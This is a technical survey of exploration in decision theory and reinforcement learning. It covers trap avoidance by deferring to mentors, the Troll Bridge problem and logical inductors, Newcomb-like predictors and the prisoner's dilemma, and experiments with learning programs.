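An agent that maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns 50 percent probability to this step never coming, and 25 percent to action 1 giving 1 from the start. Its discount factor is 0.9, so each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Trying action 1 immediately is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 on step 100 and gets 0, its probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent stops trying action 1.

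This may be sensible, but it depends entirely on what the agent believed at the start. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the result, Cohen notes that almost any policy is the best under some set of initial beliefs, so little can be said in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn. Cohen thinks exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted party.

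### Leaving exploration to an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) explains why an agent needs some outside knowledge to avoid traps. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while action b leads permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

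Kosoy's agent can instead hand a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser never enters a trap and has at least some fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long run, but it can otherwise be quite poor. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. Much as in Thompson sampling, it samples one from time to time and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It discards hypotheses that become very improbable. Before taking an action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the agent delegates.

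As the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead, its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer therefore divides the average loss by 10 and requires only 10 times as many delegations. Kosoy's proof covers environments with finitely many states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to infinitely many states by assuming that the agent can apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. The agent asks for help when it has encountered nothing similar before.

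Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares dispensed rewards, and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Mentee's mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps, and on average over 20 runs it received more reward than the mentor and more than a Thompson sampling agent and two other asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still enter a trap while taking an action it wrongly rates as best.

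A more recent design also addresses that risk. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) receives only rewards between 0 and 1, but it considers very large negative rewards possible. Once it has been receiving high rewards, it has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a lot to lose. If its expected reward falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) on step t, and these random takeovers slowly get longer.

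Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps, but this takes a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, these random periods alone would have a mentor acting about 70 percent of the time around step one million, and still about 8 percent around step 10¹¹. The theorem also allows the agent to do badly on a sparse set of steps, such as all the powers of two, of which there are only 20 below a million. The density-zero construction rules out that kind of failure but doesn't protect the agent from traps.

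When no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to decline to act. For this case, Plaut (2025) shows in *Learning When Not to Learn* that if losses are unbounded, any algorithm that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret. Plaut's alternative explores only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations close to ones it already knows.

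Diffractor also recommends deferring to a human, but mainly early on. Once an agent partly understands how the world works, it should be able to rule out most imaginary traps in other ways. It could learn about the dangers of a nuclear arsenal from small tests, or about the risks of a giant particle accelerator from experiments at lower energies. A world in which one particular action triggers a special law of physics is also more complicated than one without that law, and so less probable.

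In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy objected that some hypotheses predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then make manipulative predictions. No earlier evidence can identify them, so the agent has to delegate at that moment. Kosoy also argued that whether a situation contains a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A has a 70 percent chance of leading to heaven and a 30 percent chance of leading to hell, and B has a 50 percent chance of each. A is the better choice, and there is nothing to learn. But if we treat this as a mixture of worlds in which each action's result is fixed, A is a trap in some of them. Kosoy concluded that we can't realistically hope for an agent that avoids every trap, only for one that chooses well according to our own beliefs.

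### Troll Bridge

Exploration can also mislead an agent when every action is reversible. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent chooses each day between staying on its side of a river, for a utility of 0.5, and trying to cross a bridge. Crossing is worth 1, unless the agent crosses because of its exploration step, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose that the agent crosses on purpose with probability c and by exploring with probability e. The correct conditional expectation for crossing is

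E(U | cross) = c / (c + e).

This is above 0.5 when the agent crosses on purpose more often than by exploring. With the self-prediction clause and a small rate ε, there are two ways for the agent's behaviour to settle down:

| Usual action | What exploration does | E(U given crossing) | Average utility at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Makes the agent stay on 1% of days | 1 | 0.995 |
| Stay | Makes the agent cross on 1% of days | 0 | 0.495 |

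An agent that usually crosses the bridge sees that crossing goes well and keeps crossing. If an agent usually stays, it crosses only when its exploration clause forces it to, and the bridge blows up every time. It concludes that crossing is bad, so it keeps staying.

More exploration doesn't help, because each extra crossing causes another explosion. Unlike an enforcing trader, who loses money whenever the agent explores, a trader who bets here that crossing goes badly wins each time. The estimate of 0 is an accurate forecast of what happens when this agent crosses, but not of what would happen if it decided to cross because crossing was worth 1.

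### A proof that leads to the wrong side

In the version above, an agent that starts out optimistic can cross forever. Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits all its results to Eisenstat, describes versions in which the starting point makes no difference. In the simplest version, the agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 for crossing when the bridge blows up. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything and would give the agent a bad reason to cross.

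Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument has the same form as the one for a spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem:

1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can prove that by working through its program. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
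4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent finds the proof and doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. He doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own axioms are consistent.

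In a second version, this certainty leads to a clear mistake. The agent now uses probabilities, gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because that probability is zero. A similar proof convinces the agent that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays even if an explosion would lose it only 0.000001. A sensible agent would accept a tiny risk of such a tiny loss to gain 10.

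The two-state table helps explain why. For an agent that usually stays, the belief that crossing is bad is self-fulfilling. Löb's theorem needs this kind of link, from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad". If the agent always believes what it can prove, the theorem guarantees a proof that crossing is bad, and the agent ends up in the worse of the two states whatever it believed before. Demski reports that a logical inductor agent with an exploration step may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each day, until it notices the proof and stops. The post doesn't give the details of that argument.

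Diffractor found in *passing troll bridge* that the standard inductor seems vulnerable to the troll bridge problem. The inductor limits how much each trader can lose, but a trader can't lose anything by buying shares in a proved sentence, so it can buy as many as it likes. Once a proof appears that crossing leads to an explosion, even a poor trader can outbid a rich one that favours crossing.

This loophole also affects Garrabrant's inductor for the 5-and-10 problem. When a proof appears that outputting 10 earns 1, a small trader can overpower the enforcing trader, so Diffractor considers the original construction invalid. Diffractor suspects that the order in which proofs appear could lead an inductor to settle on either 5 or 10. But the loophole requires a proof of the payoff, so it doesn't help in the cases Eisenstat thought most important, where the agent can't prove what an action leads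 to.

To let the agent cross the bridge, Diffractor limits the number of shares a trader can move in a day to what its wealth could cover, even if the sentence has a proof. A rich trader can then keep the conditional expectation for crossing above 0.505. It pays at most 51 cents for shares that pay a dollar each time the agent crosses safely, so it tends to gain money from its opponents. The agent would ignore a proof that the bridge will blow up, so the condition that Löb's theorem requires doesn't hold and no such proof appears.

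The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that makes rapidly growing bets on settled sentences can exploit it. Diffractor says all the good properties in *Logical Induction* can still be proved for it. The argument assumes that reports of explosions don't arrive sooner than reports of safe crossings, and it relies on an unproved claim that a gambler who plays at bad odds against a much richer opponent is very unlikely ever to catch up. Diffractor calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects that a real solution won't need exploration steps. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses while still giving probability 1 to everything it has proved.

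### Is the problem fair?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Diffractor argues that Troll Bridge is a bad argument against exploration, because a troll can be designed to defeat almost any method of learning about untried actions. Some methods deliberately overestimate the value of rarely taken actions, and others add a bonus for what the agent would learn. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the overestimate or the bonus is what makes the agent cross. Even a person might fail if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual". People use randomized trials to find out what causes what, and nobody should expect good results in a world where experimenting itself triggers a penalty.

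Diffractor thought Thompson sampling might be the exception, since it has no separate exploration step. A commenter pointed out that it still acts at random, because it randomly samples what to believe. Diffractor agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed without ranking crossing highest.

This defence is convincing for the version with an exploration step. Demski says much the same about a reinforcement learner whose exploratory crossings always end in an explosion. Its reasoning is no more faulty than that of someone who keeps a hand out of the fire after getting burned every time. Garrabrant observes that exploration creates two different ways of taking the same action, which suggests that a milder form of the problem could occur without a troll. An agent that acts because its exploration clause applied may take a different amount of time to decide, or be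 easier or harder for others to predict, and either difference could change the result.

The defence is weaker against the versions based on proofs, where the agent becomes certain of an explosion whatever it believed at first. One commenter on Demski's post thought that refusing to cross was sane even then. An agent that needs proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it had better not cross. Demski replied that this argument doesn't excuse the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk.

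Demski compares the mistake to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski conceded that expecting further mistakes can be sensible after a move that looks bad for independent reasons, but the reasoning is circular when the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks bad. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

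### Would an agent remove its own exploration step?

Diffractor predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration step. AIXI, for example, always expects to do better by following its own policy than by adding exploration to it. A commenter disagreed, comparing the exploration step to the chicken rule. An agent may have good reason to keep that rule, because what it would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof. The agent might even use the rule to decide when to suspend it, for example at Troll Bridge.

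The commenter acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Keeping the chicken rule does no harm to an agent with true axioms, but an exploration step takes effect and is sometimes harmful. Löb's theorem, which underlies much of what researchers know about agents that preserve their own design, also fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95 percent probable". Results about the chicken rule may therefore not carry over to exploration.

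If the agent scores each day separately, deleting the clause always looks like an improvement, because exploring means taking an action that the agent currently rates lower. An agent that adds up its utility over many days could count the benefits of what it learns, but would have to estimate them from its current beliefs. If an enforcing trader has made the agent nearly certain that going left loses, the agent expects to learn almost nothing by going left, so it would delete the clause that could have corrected its mistake.

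## What an exploring agent learns when it faces a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's reward depends on what a predictor expected it to do. Exploration can then push the agent towards the less rewarding of two habits, even though its estimates are all accurate. This depends on whether the predictor can tell when the agent is about to explore.

### A reward for being expected to take 5

Take the agent from the 5-and-10 problem, give it an exploration rate of 0.01 and add a predictor. Each day the predictor reports a probability that the agent will take 5, and the agent's utility is

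U_n = A_n + 100 × (the predictor's probability that A_n = 5).

This is Newcomb's problem with different numbers. The agent gains 5 by taking 10 instead of 5, which corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box. The predictor gives the agent as much as 100 if it expects the agent to take 5, which corresponds to the $1 million. Dividing the payoffs by 1,000 would put them on the usual scale from 0 to 1 without changing any choice.

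Suppose first that the predictor reports the agent's own price for "A_n = 5". It then knows exactly as much as the agent does. Call this price q. A logical inductor learns its own prices, so on late days it treats 100q as a known constant:

E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) = 5 + 100q

E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) = 10 + 100q

Taking 10 looks better by 5, whatever q is. Results from exploration days support this estimate, whichever number the agent usually takes.

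| Usual choice | Price of "A_n = 5" | Utility from taking 5 | Utility from taking 10 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

An agent that usually took 5 would earn 104 on an ordinary day and 109 when it explored. It would conclude that 10 is better, and for that day it would be right, because the price of "A_n = 5" was already 0.99 when it acted. But once the agent takes 10 on ordinary days, that price falls to 0.01 and the agent's average utility falls from 104.05 to 10.95. Further exploration doesn't lead the agent back to 5, because taking 5 now earns 6 and taking 10 earns 11.

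An enforcing trader would have helped the agent here. Without exploration, a rich trader could hold the conditional expectation for 10 near zero, and the agent would take 5 every day. The price of "A_n = 5" would tend to 1, and the agent would earn 105 a day. Exploration ruins this trader, because its bets against 10 settle on days when taking 10 earns 109. This corrects the agent's false estimate, but the agent earns about 94 a day less as a result.

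This is the drawback that *Predictable Exploration* describes: by exploring unpredictably, the agent never finds out what it would earn by taking 5 predictably.

### When the predictor foresees the exploration

A predictor with more computing time can work out the day's exact prices and use the agent's rule to compute its action. It then gives 5 a probability of 1 on every day the agent takes 5, including exploration days, and 0 on every other day. Taking 5 therefore always earns 5 + 100 = 105, and taking 10 always earns 10.

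As in Garrabrant's left-or-right game, exploration keeps the prices of both actions high enough for the agent to learn these figures. The conditional expectations tend to 105 and 10, and from some day onwards the agent takes 5 except when it explores. If it explores on 1 percent of days, its average utility is

0.99 × 105 + 0.01 × 10 = 104.05.

In this case exploration works as intended, and it would ruin an enforcing trader that tried to keep the agent on 10.

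Taking 5 can look better even if the predictor foresees only some explorations. If it foresees a fraction f of them, and the agent can't tell which, then exploring changes the prediction reward by nearly 100f on average, because each foreseen exploration changes the predictor's report by nearly 1. The choice of number is worth only 5, so taking 5 looks better once f is above about one in twenty. If the predictor foresees one exploration in five, 5 looks better by about 15.

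A predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what the agent will learn. If the agent takes 10 on 99 percent of days, a predictor that always expects 10 is right 99 percent of the time. But it is wrong every time the agent takes 5, so the agent never finds out that a better-informed predictor would reward that choice. Neal assumed a predictor that is equally accurate for both choices when calculating that an accuracy of just over 50 percent is enough to favour one box in Newcomb's problem.

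If the agent explores using a physical random device that nobody can read early, unlimited computing time doesn't help the predictor. The predictor can work out that the agent takes 5 with probability 0.01, but it has to report the same figure every day. The agent is then in the same position as with a predictor that shares its prices, and it learns to take 10.

| Source of exploration | Predictor | Agent expects from 5 | Agent expects from 10 | Agent settles on | Average utility |
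|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction clause | Reports the agent's own price | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10.95 |
| Self-prediction clause | Computes the exact price and the action | 105 | 10 | 5 | 104.05 |
| Slow digits of π | Has time to compute the digits | 105 | 10 | 5 | 104.05 |
| Physical randomness | Has unlimited time but can't read the device | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10.95 |

The averages are for an agent that explores on 1 percent of days. Randomness that nobody can predict, which experimenters usually want, lowers this agent's average by about 93 against a strong predictor.

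### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

The same thing happens in a game where the other player tries to copy the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces the game with two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, whom a prosecutor holds in separate cells. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

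Suppose the agent gets 3 if its opponent cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. Mutual cooperation gives the agent 3, mutual defection gives 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 4. The opponent has the same computing power as the agent and imitates it, cooperating with the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating.

Suppose the agent starts out cooperating except on the 1 percent of days when it explores. The imitator can't predict which days those are, so at first it cooperates with probability 0.99 every day. Defecting earns the agent 3.97 on average and cooperating earns it 2.97, so the agent learns to defect. As it defects more often, the imitator cooperates less, and the agent's average falls from 2.98 to 1.02. Throughout this decline, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating on any given day. The agent treats the drop in the imitator's cooperation as a change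 in its environment that is unrelated to today's choice.

An imitator that could foresee explorations would defect on exactly the days the agent defects. Cooperation would then earn 3 and defection 1, so the agent would learn to cooperate. The imitator has to foresee a larger share of the explorations than the predictor in the 5-or-10 problem does, because the temptation is larger compared with the reward. If the imitator foresees a fraction f of them, cooperation is worth about 3f more than if it foresees none. The agent gives up 1 by cooperating, so f has to be above about one third.

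### Agent Simulates Predictor

The predictor may also be weaker than the agent. Researchers call this problem Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent has enough time to work out what the predictor has already concluded. *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a 2018 research post, writes it for a logical inductor. The predictor is the agent's own inductor one day earlier, and

U_n = 1,000,000 × P_(n−1)("A_n = 1") + 1,000 if A_n = 2,

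where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both.

An agent that explores does not learn to expect about $1,000 from taking both boxes, as hoped. With that estimate, and one of about $1,000,000 for taking one box, it would take one box, and the predictor would learn to expect that. But if an exploring agent usually takes one box, the predictor's probability that it will do so is 0.99 even on the days when it takes both. The agent earns $991,000 on those days and $990,000 on the others, so it switches to taking both boxes. The predictor's probability of one box then falls to 0.01, and the agent's average earnings fall from $990,010 a day to $10,990.

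*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) considers a predictor that fills the box if it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take one box. The predictor runs its inductor for less time than the agent does, but it still learns to predict the agent correctly if the agent settles into one habit. The agent can run the predictor's whole computation before choosing, and whether it finds the box full or empty, taking both boxes gains it another $1,000. More time to think only makes the agent more certain that it should take both boxes, and the predictor, having learned to expect this, leaves the box empty.

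In older versions of the problem, the agent searches for proofs, and the predictor has less time than the agent but stronger axioms. The agent uses Peano arithmetic alone. The predictor might, for example, also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and fill the box if it can prove that the agent takes only one. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* points out that such an agent could win by stopping early, since a very short deliberation that ends in taking one box has a short proof, which the predictor will find. But the agent would have to stop soon enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning and still think long enough to check that the predictor's conclusions are sound. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any length of deliberation would meet both requirements.

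Demski notes that the difference in axioms stops mattering for logical inductors, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger systems. Only the difference in computing time remains. The agent can work out everything the predictor knew, so the predictor's report is a constant in the agent's calculation, just as the agent's own price was in the 5-or-10 problem.

### Exploration that never finishes

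A predictor that foresees exploration can also prevent it. In the thought experiment Parfit's Hitchhiker, someone stranded in the desert meets a driver who is very good at reading intentions. The driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker no longer needs the driver and would rather keep the money.

Suppose the problem repeats and a day in the desert is merely unpleasant, so that an agent can learn from experience. Reaching town and paying is worth 90, reaching town and keeping the money is worth 100, and staying in the desert is worth 0. The driver predicts perfectly, so an agent that always pays gets 90 a day.

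Now the agent decides to explore by refusing to pay the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. The next day the agent still intends to refuse, so the driver leaves it there again. Because the agent never reaches town, it never completes the exploration, and it gets 0 every day from then on.

Tying the exploration to the date fixes this. If the agent plans to refuse on one day in a hundred, whether or not it is in town, it spends that day in the desert and returns to town the next. It then averages 89.1. But it still never learns what happens when it keeps the money, because it is in town only on days when it pays. An evidential agent might infer from this pattern that somebody is predicting it. That inference would be harder for AIXI, because its model of the world treats its own actions as outside inputs and cannot represent anything that predicts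 them.

The self-prediction clause creates a similar trap when it governs what the agent does after an observation. Suppose that in town the agent looks up its probability of refusing to pay, and refuses if this is below 0.01. Whenever the agent is really in town, it pays, because the driver brings it there only after foreseeing that it will. If it reached town on infinitely many days, the inductor would learn this, and the probability of refusing would fall towards zero. The clause would then make the agent refuse, so the driver would not have brought it to town. The agent can therefore reach town on only finitely many days. After that, no bet about its behaviour in town settles, and the driver keeps finding that it would refuse.

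### A bit that the predictor cannot see

In the 5-or-10 problem, a predictor that foresees exploration leads the agent to the better habit. Garrabrant's second obstacle for these agents is a case where it doesn't. Each day a fair coin sets a bit b_n to 0 or 1. The agent sees the bit before it chooses. The predictor is far stronger than the agent in every other respect, but it won't learn the bit until much later. The utility is

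U_n = A_n + b_n × 100 × (the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5, given b_n = 0).

When the bit is 1, the agent's reward depends on what it would have done if the bit had been 0. When the bit is 0, the second term is zero. If we ignore exploration and assume that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do in each case, the agent can follow one of four policies.

| Choice when the bit is 0 | Choice when the bit is 1 | Utility when the bit is 0 | Utility when the bit is 1 | Average |
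|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that could commit before seeing the bit would choose the second policy, but the exploring agent settles on the first. If the bit is 0, taking 10 earns 10 and taking 5 earns 5, and exploration confirms both figures. If the bit is 1, the predictor's report describes a situation the agent is not in. Taking 5 doesn't change the report, even when the predictor foresees that choice, so taking 10 is again better by 5. Exploration gives the agent correct information about both cases, but the agent still averages 10.

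If nobody knew the bit, the problem would be much like the earlier one. The prediction would be worth 50 on average, and the agent would learn to take 5 if the predictor foresaw exploration. Looking at the bit before choosing lowers the agent's average payoff from about 55 to about 10.

People also face situations where what they do in one case determines how others treat them in another. Someone who refuses to comment only when they have a secret gives it away by refusing. To protect the secret, they also have to refuse when they have nothing to hide, even though this is a little awkward socially. Poker players bet on weak hands partly so that opponents will pay to see their strong ones.

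Because of the hidden bit, the agent would also want to change its own program. Before the bit appears, the agent can foresee that it will take 10 either way, for an average of 10. It would rather commit in advance to taking 5 when the bit is 0. A decision rule is not stable under reflection if an agent would want to abandon it before using it, and we can learn little from analysing such a rule about how an agent able to rewrite itself would end up behaving.

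### Is the agent evidential or causal?

The agent chooses by conditional expectation, as evidential decision theory recommends. But when the predictor shares its prices, the agent takes 10, the choice causal decision theory recommends.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares evidential and causal decision theory using the example of a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then evidence of future cancer even if it does no harm. An evidential agent that knows only the statistics may therefore avoid smoking, while a causal agent ignores the correlation. But if the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge, and the agent has already noticed how strong its urge is, then whether it smokes gives no further evidence about the lesion, and the two calculations agree. Philosophers call this argument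 the tickle defence of evidential decision theory.

A logical inductor's prices work like the urge. In the first version of the 5-or-10 problem, the predictor's report depends on the agent only through the price q. The agent already knows q, so its action carries no further information about the report. The evidential and causal values of taking 10 are therefore both 10 + 100q.

The same holds for any decision problem written as a causal diagram, under three conditions. The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, so that the conditional expectations exist. It must know how likely it is to take each action. And nothing in its surroundings can be correlated with the remaining randomness in its choice, except as a result of that choice. Exploration satisfies the first condition and self-prediction the second, at least approximately.

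A predictor that can predict exploration violates the third condition. Its report jumps from 0 to 1 when the price of "A_n = 5" moves from just above 0.01 to just below it, and the agent can't know its own price precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 0.01. The agent's action therefore gives it new evidence about the report, and the evidential value of taking 5 rises to 105.

In that case, a causal agent's choice depends on where it got its causal model. If it knows that the predictor made its report first, it holds the report fixed, finds that 10 is better by 5, and takes 10. If it builds the model from its own experiments, it finds that the report is 1 whenever its exploration step picks 5 and 0 whenever the step picks 10. Someone who found this pattern in a randomized trial would conclude that the action causes the report. A causal agent that trusted its experiments in this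 way would also take 5.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes exploration as a way of cutting the links between an agent's action and whatever predicts it. The agent tries to make its action unpredictable, then treats anything that still correlates with the action as an effect of it. This helps in a game such as matching pennies, where an opponent who can predict the agent wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it removes a link that would have allowed both players to cooperate.

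The argument doesn't make the two theories equivalent for every agent. Philosophers generally accept that they agree for an agent with perfect self-knowledge, but want a theory of rational choice that also covers agents without it. A person facing Newcomb's boxes, for example, usually can't say how likely they are to take only one. But for an agent built on a logical inductor, replacing evidential expectations with causal ones would not recover the average of 104.05 when the predictor shares its prices, because both calculations take the agent's general habit as given and evaluate only today's action.

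### Experiments with learning programs

Ordinary reinforcement learning programs behave similarly. They keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They report that the algorithms found the solution with the highest expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor means taking one box.

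In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite result with a different kind of predictor. Its prediction depends on the program's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses), not on the action it then takes. If the program takes one box with probability p, then one box earns 10p on average and both boxes earn 10p + 5, so taking both is always better by 5, as in the first version of the 5-or-10 problem. But a program that always took one box would earn 10 a round, while one that always took both would earn 5.

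Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the program follows that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The theorem requires the program's estimates to become accurate for every action, so in practice the program must keep exploring forever. If the estimates need to be accurate only for actions the program keeps taking, it could also settle on taking only one box, just as the enforcing trader could keep the agent choosing 5.

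Bell and colleagues' predictor differs from the usual one in predicting the program's policy, meaning the probability of each action, rather than the action itself. If it predicted the action with some fixed accuracy, and the program couldn't hide its choice by randomizing, the program would face an ordinary learning problem. With their payoffs and an accuracy of 90 percent, taking one box would earn 9 on average and taking both would earn 6, so the program would learn to take one. This may account for the earlier result. They consider a predictor of policies more realistic for AI systems, because anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities, but a program can at least choose its actions pseudorandomly according to them.

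In their everyday example, a self-driving car in a trial chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving prevents accidents while making journeys only slightly longer. Once the manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys then take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

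Some problems prevent these programs from converging. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy program takes the action it estimates to be best except when it explores, so it never chooses both cities with equal probability and can't converge.

Bell and colleagues also tested a program that chooses more smoothly. Its probabilities depend on how far apart its estimates are, and they gradually concentrate on the best action. In the version they used, going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Over at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each setting, the program reliably found this policy if its choices concentrated slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts ten times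 as much as a win, neither kind of program settled in any of the five runs plotted for each. The ε-greedy programs favoured one move after another for longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these programs never converge in this game.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use such problems to test agents. Their environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations it never meets, as the predictor does in the hidden-bit problem. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only by taking its own behaviour into account, so they propose its average score as a measure of self-reflection.

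Training of this kind can also change the opinions a language model expresses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training the model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. In 1,000 samples after training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to endorse causal decision theory, and the change extended to abstract questions. The imitator example suggests a possible reason, which is that if the two copies sample their answers separately, neither foresees the other's random departures from habit, and defecting earns more however often the other cooperates.

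A program can avoid the problem by evaluating whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An infra-Bayesian program keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them, and judges each policy by its worst case. This one considers a range of probabilities for taking one box and picks the one with the best guaranteed average. In the test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the program's policy and was between 50 and 100 percent accurate.

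If the predictor's accuracy is R, always taking one box earns 10R dollars on average and always taking both earns 10(1 − R) + 1, so taking one box is better when R is above 0.55. At 90 percent accuracy, the two policies earn $9 and $2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when R was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test didn't involve learning. They compared the program with ordinary reinforcement learners only on other tasks, in which the rewards don't depend on the policy. On Newcomb's problem, they compared it only with what causal and evidential decision theory would recommend, and they acknowledge that an evidential agent would also take one box. But the predictor here reads the policy, as in the problem that Bell and colleagues studied, so for any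 fixed policy, taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking one. A learner that estimates the value of single actions and keeps exploring could therefore settle only on taking both, and at 90 percent accuracy it would earn $2 a round.

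## Designs that explore differently or avoid random exploration

Random exploration doesn't show an agent what it would earn by taking an action regularly, which it needs to know in Newcomb's problem. Researchers have tried to let the predictor foresee the exploration, or to avoid random exploration altogether. Most of these designs have been described only in research posts with sketched arguments.

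### Choosing a policy with an earlier market

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski proposes splitting each decision between an early state of the market and a late one. Suppose today is day 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. The agent might proceed as follows:

1. It runs its inductor only as far as day 20. Using the day-20 prices, it compares a list of policies by the utility it expects on the assumption that it chooses each one, and picks the best. If the day-20 price of "the agent chooses this policy" is below ε for some policy, it chooses that policy instead.
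2. It runs the inductor on to day 1,048,576 and hands the new prices to the chosen policy, which is a program that reads them and outputs an action.

The exploration clause refers to day-20 prices, so the day-20 traders can't predict when it will apply. The early market therefore keeps learning about every policy on the list. But a predictor that runs the inductor to day 1,000 can compute the day-20 prices exactly, identify the policy the agent has chosen and work out what that policy will do.

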